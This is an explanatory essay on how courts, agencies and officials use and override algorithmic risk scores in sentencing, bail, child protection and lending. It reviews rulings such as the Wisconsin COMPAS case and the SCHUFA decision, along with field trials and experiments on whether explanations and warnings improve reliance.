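Courts have mostly avoided putting a number on the weight a score deserves. Wisconsin's supreme court lets judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help decide whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. These rules are hard to follow together, because an offender whom the judge does not divert goes to prison. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicted that, other things being equal, a high score would still make a defendant much less likely to avoid prison.

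The court added that a score must not be "determinative" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The two are hard to separate. Suppose a judge refuses probation when the risk is above 30 percent, and everything else in the file puts a defendant at 20 percent. If a flag from the tool raises that estimate to 36 percent, the score has determined the outcome, even though the judge weighed everything else too. A judge who must never let this happen can use the score only when it would not change the decision.

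A more generous reading is that the court wanted to stop judges from relying on the score alone. If so, it chose a poor test. The trial judge satisfied it by saying that he would have imposed the same sentence without a score. It would have been more useful to ask whether he would have granted probation if the score had been low.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined Bradley's opinion, would have gone further and required judges to explain on the record how relevant the tool was to the sentence and what its strengths and weaknesses were. An appeal court could at least check such an explanation for double counting. She also wrote that the supreme court itself knew little about COMPAS. At the hearing the judges repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

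The Canadian ruling comes closer to the arithmetic because it ties the use of a score to evidence of its accuracy. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the information it uses accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers scores, so the service must make sure that it relies on scores that predict strongly and not on those that predict poorly. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about Indigenous prisoners. The service had known of doubts about them since 2000 and had done no research to settle the question. To keep using the tools, it had to study how they worked for this group and, if the results required it, qualify, change or stop their use.

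This puts the duty on the agency instead of the prisoner, but the ruling gave Ewert little immediate help. He had first complained 18 years earlier, and the declaration he won did not overturn any decision staff had made with the scores. His constitutional claims failed because he had not shown that the tools were useless for Indigenous prisoners or that they overestimated their risk. Two of the nine judges thought the law required the service only to record test results correctly.

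Whether European law restricts the use of a score depends partly on how much weight the score has in practice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

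The judges were partly trying to make sure that applicants could get an explanation. SCHUFA had refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't seen. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either of them. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

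The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site. An agency can collect the same kind of evidence by counting how often its officials follow a score, but the count doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. The figures would be the same for officials who almost always accept an excellent score and for officials who approve a bad one without reading the file. The judges also gave no percentage at which a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score, so an agency whose staff follow it in two cases out of three can't be sure whether they meet that test.

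The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has advised ministers on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications, in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In July 2025 it published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful. Under that guidance, the person reviewing a case must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The next month, the authority's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged the tax administration to draw up a plan for checking its selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR.

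This is better advice than the Wisconsin rule, because evidence outside the inputs can justify raising an estimate from 36 percent to 53. Reviewers can follow it only if they know what the inputs are, so agencies have a practical reason to disclose them to their own staff. But it doesn't specify how far each additional fact should move the estimate. Other rules are even less specific. In his 2022 survey, Green found that none of the policies requiring "meaningful" oversight gave a standard for judging whether a review was meaningful. A 2025 Virginia statute requires a human decision-maker in matters such as bail, sentencing and parole, but it doesn't specify how far that person may defer to a tool.

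### Whether "one factor among others" is usable advice

Three officials who see the same flag could estimate the risk very differently. The first ignores it and leaves the risk at 20 percent. The second multiplies the odds by 2.25 and gets 36 percent. The third thinks computers are rarely wrong, multiplies the odds by ten and gets 71 percent. All three could write that the score was one factor among others, and a court that read their reasons could not tell which had used it properly. Indiana's supreme court trusted trial judges to give risk tools "appropriate weight", which also leaves open how much a score should change the estimate.

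The phrase is somewhat useful because it makes clear that officials must read the rest of the file and may disagree with the score, which matters in an office where staff feel obliged to follow it. Courts also have a good reason not to prescribe a fixed multiplier, since the right one varies between tools, places and groups, and over time. But someone who knows only that a score is one factor doesn't know whether to treat it as weak or strong evidence.

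An agency could write better instructions for its staff using figures it should already have. In the example, they might read: "Of 100 people here with this flag, about 36 reoffended, compared with 20 in 100 overall. The score already counts age, arrests and past supervision. If you depart from it, name a fact that is not on this list." Staff could still misjudge how much the new fact matters, but a supervisor could see which fact they used and later check whether similar departures had turned out well.

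Wisconsin could not have given its judges such instructions in 2016, because it had no validation study of its own and the tool's weights were secret. The court required officials to warn judges about both gaps so that judges could better assess "the appropriate weight" of the score, but judges would have needed the missing information to work that out.

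## What officials do when they are given a score

Wisconsin's supreme court left judges to decide how much a COMPAS score should count. Researchers can measure how much scores count in practice by comparing decisions officials made with and without them. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews such studies of courts and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A trial in child protection found larger benefits, although staff did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

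### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25 percent of non-violent offenders out of jail or prison, and it chose a points score to pick them. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if they had no violent convictions and the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the judge received a cover sheet with a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

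*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for recommending diversion, who were otherwise much alike. Those recommended for diversion were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases in which it was made. In a survey of Virginia judges, 38 percent said that they relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge likened using the score to going to a psychic.

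Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after 2002. The total use of jail and prison for eligible defendants did not change, because judges became harsher on people without a tick as they became more lenient with people who had one. If judges had learned something new about risk from the score, this shift should have reduced crime. The researchers found no robust evidence of a reduction, and their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

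Age is part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison added only nine. But judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who diverts a 20-year-old for this reason may still think he is likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that simulations like the one of New York bail decisions exaggerate how often judges misjudge risk.

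Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the judges were better than the tool at spotting risk. They built a second predictor, using more of each defendant's criminal history, to see whether judges departed from the official score when it had missed something, and found no sign that they did.

Judges' discretion also affected some groups more than others. After the tool arrived, the incarceration rate for defendants under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to the rate for older defendants. The relative increase would have been about 15 points if judges had always followed the tool's advice. Statewide, the gap between Black and white defendants did not detectably change, though the estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most strongly to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants,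 partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants.

The study has gaps. About 30 percent of apparently eligible defendants never received a score, and most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors partly made many of the decisions attributed to judges. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the tool, fewer people would have been incarcerated but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether the overrides did harm therefore depends on how much one thinks youth should count in sentencing.

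### Advice as cover

Virginia introduced another tool in 2001, for people convicted of sexual offences. It could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range for people with high scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after it was introduced. Sentences rose for people just above the first cutoff, compared with those just below it, but judges evidently became much more lenient with people whose scores were low.

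Stevenson and Doleac think low scores gave judges political cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a notorious crime may lose their job, but nobody hears about the prisoner who would have been harmless if released. A low score lets the judge point to a second opinion. Several judges offered this explanation too. It is hard to argue that judges instead learned from the scores that these offenders were safer than they had thought, because the tool ranked people without giving any percentages.

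In June 2011 Kentucky, which already used risk scores, added a recommendation that judges not demand money bail from lower-risk defendants. This allowed the economist Alex Albright to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff, before and after the change, and found that the recommendation increased the use of bail without money by about 50 percent. Judges may have worried less about making a mistake when they could blame it partly on the recommendation.

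Judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. In an earlier version of the study, from 2019, Albright also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, which further widened the statewide racial gap.

Stevenson had already studied the same Kentucky reform in 2018, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the number of people they released rose only slightly, presumably because many defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway. Even this effect wore off as judges returned to their old habits. An agency that measures a tool's effect in its first few months may therefore be measuring an effect that won't last.

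### A trial that changed decisions but not outcomes

Dane County, Wisconsin, unlike Virginia and Kentucky, decided at random which cases a judge would see a score in. It did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, in a trial of the PSA, the nine-factor bail tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only if the number was even. The printout contained the defendant's scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or record.

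The main choice was between cash bail, which a defendant must pay to be released, and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first part of the trial. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30.1 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it. In most disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the tool. Even with the printout, the judge chose a signature bond in 48 percent of the cases where the tool recommended cash bail.

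The judge followed the advice somewhat more often, but it is harder to find out whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants with the tool and 1,000 without it, and in each group gives 750 a signature bond and 250 cash bail. Without the tool, 200 of the 750 miss court, and with it 180 do. Because the defendants were divided at random, about the same number in each group would have missed court if everyone had been given a signature bond. With the tool, the judge must therefore have set cash bail for about 20 more of the people who would have missed court. Since the judge set cash bail for 250 people in each group, about 20 fewer of them would have appeared on a signature bond. Each type of error has fallen by about 20, although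 nobody can identify the individual mistakes.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that if the court had always followed the tool, it would have required cash bail from considerably more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. However, the recommendations came from combining the PSA scores with a local table, and a more lenient table would have produced fewer of these errors. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the county's recommendations than against the scores.

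*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, including two years of follow-up. The tool shifted decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court had the tool, compared with 58 percent when it did not. But 28 percent of all defendants in the tool group later committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference probably due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

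They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have ranked people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference to how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect tool could have prevented very little misconduct. A county in that position might do better to reconsider cash bail than to look for a more accurate score.

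### Which judges gain by overriding

An average can hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in which judges had overridden an algorithm's recommendation. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate how the defendants each judge detained would have behaved if released. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

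The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Meehl's broken-leg example describes much the same skill.

The study is the best evidence that overrides usually make bail predictions worse, but it doesn't show that courts should forbid them, since a ban would also stop the judges who improve on the tool. Telling judges how their own past overrides turned out would be better, although a judge with few cases would wait years for a meaningful figure. The findings also differ from those in Dane County, where obeying the tool would have produced more errors than the judge did. A court therefore can't rely on results from elsewhere to tell whether its judges are better or worse than its tool.

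### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

For some time after August 2016, a computer fault caused Allegheny County's child protection screening tool to show wrong scores for some families, often because database searches returned zeros instead of the true numbers. The fault made it possible to study how call screeners responded to wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score the screeners saw with the score the tool should have shown. The data covered 11,802 reports of suspected abuse or neglect, from before and after the tool's introduction.

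The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 percent of reports before and after they had it, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have put them in the top group, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Screeners also used their own judgment. When the software labelled a case for mandatory investigation, which a screener could refuse only with a supervisor's approval, staff investigated 66 percent of the time. When the fault had caused the label, they investigated 57 percent of the time. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 percent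 of the others they visited in that range, so the screeners seem to have had good reasons for choosing those families.

The screeners could listen to the caller and look up the family's records in the data system the tool drew on, so they could find earlier reports that the tool had failed to count. They had all learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after a tool is introduced will ever acquire the same skill.

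The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the model's own correct output, whatever later happened to the child. Most of the errors were small, and a family shown an 18 that should have been a 17 is not an obvious case for an override. Staff also investigated more than half of the cases with false labels, so their checking was far from complete. The study is good evidence that officials can notice a fault in a tool's data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated score will predict badly.

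### Fewer injured children, with no more investigations

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran the most encouraging trial so far, in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They point out that the early Dane County data covered a single judge, while their trial involved about 170 social workers. These workers decided in teams of about five which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, a team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's removal from home, like Allegheny's score. Teams did not have to consult the scores, but they recorded them in at least 73 percent of the cases where scores were available.

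Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state, because the agency's decisions could have influenced its own records. They linked the hospital records to the 4,681 children and built an index from six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. Children whose teams could see the score did slightly better on this index, by 0.05 standard deviations. They had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions with an injury, about 132 for every 1,000 children compared with 166. Proportionally, the difference was largest for extreme cases. About six in 1,000 children with the tool were among the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with about 15 in 1,000 without it.

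The teams achieved this without carrying out more investigations or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. Children the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm when the teams had the tool.

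The teams' notes suggest how the tool helped. The score summarised the family's history with child protection but did not reflect the new allegation. Teams that saw it wrote more about custody, siblings and what had changed since earlier reports. The score may have saved them from searching old records, leaving more time for the new report. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained words like "unclear". But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history.

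They also asked whether the county should have forced teams to investigate every child with a top score. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate came to more harm than the average child, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. With the tool, the difference was only 0.1. The teams had already found most of the dangerous cases in that group, so a rule would have added many investigations for little gain.

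The trial's effect on racial disparities was promising but uncertain. In the comparison group, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, and the tool appeared to close that gap. But the sample included only about 170 Black children, and some subgroups had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills have corrected an earlier draft that reported a highly significant reduction in disparities between groups, because the significance came from an error in how their software ran the test. In the revised version of February 2026, the estimated reductions are still large, but chance could explain them.

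The main result also calls for some caution. If there were no real effect, a difference in the harm index at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 4.6 percent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5 percent. For injury admissions alone, the figure was 6.8 percent. The trial detected no change in new reports to the agency or in removals from home, and the county was richer and whiter than most. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) tested a similar tool in another agency and found slightly shorter discussions, but the pandemic disrupted their trial, and it was too small to detect effects on children's health.

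Even so, Colorado is an exception to Green's pessimistic view of human oversight. The Colorado teams had to combine the score with an allegation that was not in the tool's data, which is easier than judging whether the score was right.

### When officials hardly ever disagree

Spanish officials override scores much less often. VioGén is a police system that estimates the risk of further violence against women who have reported a partner or former partner. Officials told the *New York Times* in 2024 that police accept its score about 95 percent of the time. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. In Catalonia's prisons, RisCanvi estimates several risks, including reoffending and violence, and its scores influence parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in about 3 percent of cases.

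Figures like these may reflect automation bias, but they may also arise because officials answer many of the questions from which both tools calculate a score. A police officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger can express that view in the answers, before any score appears, and then has little reason to change the result. An official can also adjust the answers until the score looks right. The tools in Colorado and Allegheny took their data from existing records, so staff who disagreed with a score had to do so openly. This makes it hard to compare rates of agreement between a tool that officials fill in themselves and one that draws on a database.

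To find out whether police agree with VioGén in the right cases, researchers would have to follow women whose risk level an officer raised and compare them with similar women whose level stayed the same. Even this would be difficult, because a higher level brings more police protection, which may prevent the violence that would have shown that the officer was right.

### What helps officials catch errors

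Officials need relevant information that the score doesn't already include. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, the Allegheny screeners had the call and the original records, and the successful 10 percent of bail judges seem to have used facts outside the algorithm. Extra information isn't enough by itself, however. The Dane County judge had a police account of every arrest, but seeing the score did not improve the judge's decisions. A description of the alleged offence may be weak evidence of whether someone will return to court, while a report of a bruised child is direct evidence of danger to that child.

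It also helps if staff know which information they are expected to add. Colorado's agency left current concerns out of the tool, partly to remind workers that their expertise mattered. This also reduced the risk of counting the same evidence twice, because the score did not already reflect what was in the new report. An agency that feeds every available fact into its model may get a more accurate score but leave its staff with less to contribute.

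Time probably matters too, though none of these studies deliberately varied it. The Colorado teams spent at least 15 minutes on about a quarter of their cases, and the tool's benefits were concentrated in those cases. They were also the harder cases, so the extra time may not explain the benefits. Still, if an agency adopts a tool so that each official can handle more cases, officials will have less time to check it.

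Officials almost everywhere get little feedback on their decisions. A bail judge who hears only about the releases that went wrong is likely to grow more cautious over the years without becoming more accurate. Child protection staff can learn more, because an investigator visits the families they select, but they may hear nothing about the families they don't select.

Some tools are also harder for officials to disagree with than others. In Virginia, a judge could refuse to divert a low-risk defendant without writing down a reason, because the usual sentence still complied with the guidelines. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a mandatory label, yet they and their supervisors rejected a third of those labels. A modest requirement like this can be useful because it makes officials stop and explain their decision. It becomes harmful when it applies to disagreement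 in only one direction or when officials fear blame. Kentucky's experience suggests that judges who fear blame for a release will welcome lenient advice, but the same fear could lead them to accept harsh advice that the case file contradicts.

### How much the officials could inspect

Most of these studies compared officials who had a score with officials who did not, so they can't show whether a readable formula helps. The tools also differed in what they let officials see:

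| Place | What officials could see | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The full points sheet, but no percentage risk | Either side of a cutoff, and before and after the tool |
| Kentucky | A risk level based on a list of characteristics | With and without a recommendation |
| Dane County | The scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, with a published formula | With and without the printout |
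| Allegheny | A score or label without an explanation, and the family's records separately | Correct and incorrect scores |
| Colorado | The score, the chance of removal and the kinds of facts used, but no reasons for a particular score | With and without the score |

The most readable tools, in Virginia and Dane County, did not detectably improve outcomes, and the least readable ones were in the two places where staff did best. This is evidence against the idea that judges will use a score well simply because they can look up the points. It does not show that secrecy helps, because courts and child protection agencies differ in many other ways, and the Dane County tool ranked people poorly, which openness could not have fixed.

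Knowing a tool's inputs may matter more than knowing their weights. Colorado's workers understood that the score summarised history and left out the new allegation, and supervisors still remembered this correctly at the end of the trial. That was enough for them to see that they had to consider the allegation themselves. They did not know which of several hundred possible facts the final model used, because the county and the developers had agreed not to disclose this.

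The Allegheny screeners corrected many individual scores, but the tool did not show them the facts behind a score, so they had little chance of noticing that the same fault had caused all the errors. A screen that displayed "earlier reports: 0" for a family with a long history might have exposed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues also see a risk in such a display, because screeners who trusted the summary might have stopped opening the original records, which had the correct numbers.

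## Whether seeing a tool's logic and limits improves reliance

Supporters of inspectable tools often assume that officials who understand a tool will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Laboratory experiments can test this better than the field studies because they can give every participant the same score and vary how much of the model each one sees.

Seeing a tool's logic and limits improves reliance only if officials can read the model well enough to predict what it will do with a case, notice when it has gone wrong, and act on what they notice. In experiments, people learn to read a short model. They are much worse at noticing its failures, and some who knew about a serious flaw followed the model's advice anyway.

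### Reading the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate what apartments in New York had sold for. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 online participants saw the same apartments, and all but a comparison group also saw a model's prediction for each one. The groups that saw predictions differed only in how the model was presented to them. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

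Participants who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which is easy to remember. Participants who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, had similar results.

This supports Rudin's preference for very short models. It also suggests that an agency can publish a long formula without making the tool easier to understand. If the developer of COMPAS released the weights for its more than 130 inputs, judges would probably be no better at predicting its scores.

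However, participants who could read the short formula did not use it any better. On ordinary apartments, their estimates strayed from the model's predictions about as far as did those of people given the eight-fact model with hidden weights. Straying made their estimates less accurate, because the model was better at the task than they were. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the short formula but did not follow it more closely.

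### Noticing a failure

The researchers also included apartments that the model would misprice. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Every group with a model overestimated the price compared with people who had no model. Participants who could see the weights corrected the model's price less than those who could not, although their screens showed that it added $350,000 per bathroom.

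Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload was the cause. People who focus on the numbers in a formula may pay less attention to the apartment. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but participants who saw the weights also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

The researchers had designed these cases by reading the formula, seeing how much it added for a bathroom, and working out which apartments would expose the mistake. An auditor looking for weaknesses before a tool goes into use is in a similar position, as is a defence lawyer examining one client's score. An official who handles one file after another is more like the participants. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on officials to catch errors by reading the formula, but it doesn't weaken the case for showing the formula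 to auditors or the people scored.

Explanations of individual scores have not done much better. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), 1,156 online participants estimated the chance that real defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Another 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 people. The tools had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.71, typical of those that courts and lenders use. Some participants saw only the risk score, while others also saw which facts had raised or lowered it.

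The explanations did not make predictions more accurate. Participants who saw them relied more on the scores that proved more accurate when making predictions about borrowers, but less on such scores when making predictions about defendants. Whatever they saw, participants could not reliably judge the tool's accuracy or their own.

That is a demanding test of reliance. If a well-calibrated tool gives five borrowers a 20 percent risk, one will typically default, and the score will look bad for that borrower even though nobody could have known which one it would be. Participants also had little basis for a good override, because they had only the facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex, and an explanation of the tool couldn't supply the facts they were missing. The experiment doesn't show how well officials would use a tool when they have information it lacks.

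A much larger body of evidence also gives little support to the idea that explanations help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with a machine's help did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but somewhat worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor statements of the machine's confidence made a detectable difference.

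It did matter whether people were better at the task than the machine. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the machine 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the machine 73 percent, and together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

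Formulas usually predict reoffending more accurately than unaided judgement does, so the task is probably more like spotting fake reviews. An agency that wants its staff to override the score well might gain more from improving their knowledge of the work than from explaining the score to them. But the average results may not apply to every office, because results varied enormously between experiments, and an explanation could help in some tasks and hurt in others.

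### Acting on a known flaw

Even an official who sees that a tool is unfair may follow it. The European Commission's research centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

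About a third of the professionals had no tool. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the generic tool's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, including sex and nationality.

The professionals followed the generic tool as often as the fair one, even though they could see that the generic tool was discriminatory. Without a tool, they had tended to favour women. With the fair tool that preference disappeared, and with the generic tool they favoured men. Even when a tool rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only slightly more than half the time, so they were not following it blindly.

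Money may explain part of this, because most participants would have earned more by always following either tool. Some may have understood the bias and accepted it. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tools. The study is therefore good evidence that showing professionals a tool's discrimination is not enough when they benefit from following its advice, though only weak evidence that they can't recognise discrimination. A benefits office that rewards staff for finding more fraud per check would give them a similar reason to follow an unfair score.

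People may also follow advice selectively because it fits a prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. In a study of 904 people, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

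The researchers then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this pattern. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to the danger. If so, officials may learn more from a vivid case of harm than from a formula. But the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, and nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

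### Ways of conveying limits

An agency can tell its staff about a tool's limits without asking them to study the formula. Wisconsin's supreme court chose to warn judges in writing about COMPAS's limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warning on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warning changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but it did not change their bail decisions, nor did it make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

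Plainer wording did not help, and neither did adding that the tool's predictions were not very accurate. An error rate applies equally to every score, so an official can't use it to tell which flag to override. The only version that clearly changed decisions combined strong graphical warnings with payment for correct answers and feedback on each case. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that participants then followed the tool less, but mostly moved away from the advice that was closer to the truth.

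A warning about a particular case has worked better. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model's inflated prices more than the others did, and those who saw the model's weights were no longer at a disadvantage.

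This is the best evidence for flagging cases that are unlike a tool's training data, but the researchers knew in advance which apartments the model would get wrong. An agency would need a second model to find such cases, and that model would raise false alarms. It might flag a 70-year-old facing a first charge because the training data contained few people like him, without showing whether his score was too high or too low. Staff who saw many unhelpful flags might start to ignore them.

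Green and Chen tested two other methods, feedback and asking for the participant's own estimate first. They marked each prediction with this formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

mark = 1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²

Higher marks are better. These were the averages:

| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
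| The risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The risk score, after giving their own estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The risk score, with feedback after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The tool's own predictions, for comparison | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Feedback removed almost all the benefit of the score for defendants and about half of it for borrowers. After seeing the first outcome, many participants began to predict 0 or 100 percent, presumably because each outcome either happened or did not. For people whose true risk is 30 percent, predicting 30 percent earns an average mark of 0.79, while always predicting zero earns 0.70.

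Feedback seems to have helped the people who predicted reoffending without a tool in Lin, Jung and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't reliably teach people to trust a good score. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi told participants the true outcome of each case and found that this did not make them follow the tool's advice more.

None of these experiments gave people a record of how their own overrides had turned out, so there is no experimental evidence yet that such a record would help. But people would learn much more from the results of 50 overrides than from a single outcome.

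More evidence supports asking people for an estimate before showing them the score. This approach produced the best average marks, and it also seems to have trained people, since their first estimates, made before they saw the score for that case, were better than those of participants who never saw a score.

Giving an estimate first also reduced racial differences in how Green and Chen's participants used the tool. When participants saw only the score, and it was higher than people's unaided estimates, they moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12 percent of the way for white defendants. Among those who gave an estimate first, this gap was 7 percentage points instead of 38. Green and Chen measured the movement from a different starting point in that group, so the two gaps aren't fully comparable. But the racial gap in how far final predictions departed from the score,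 a simpler measure, also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.6.

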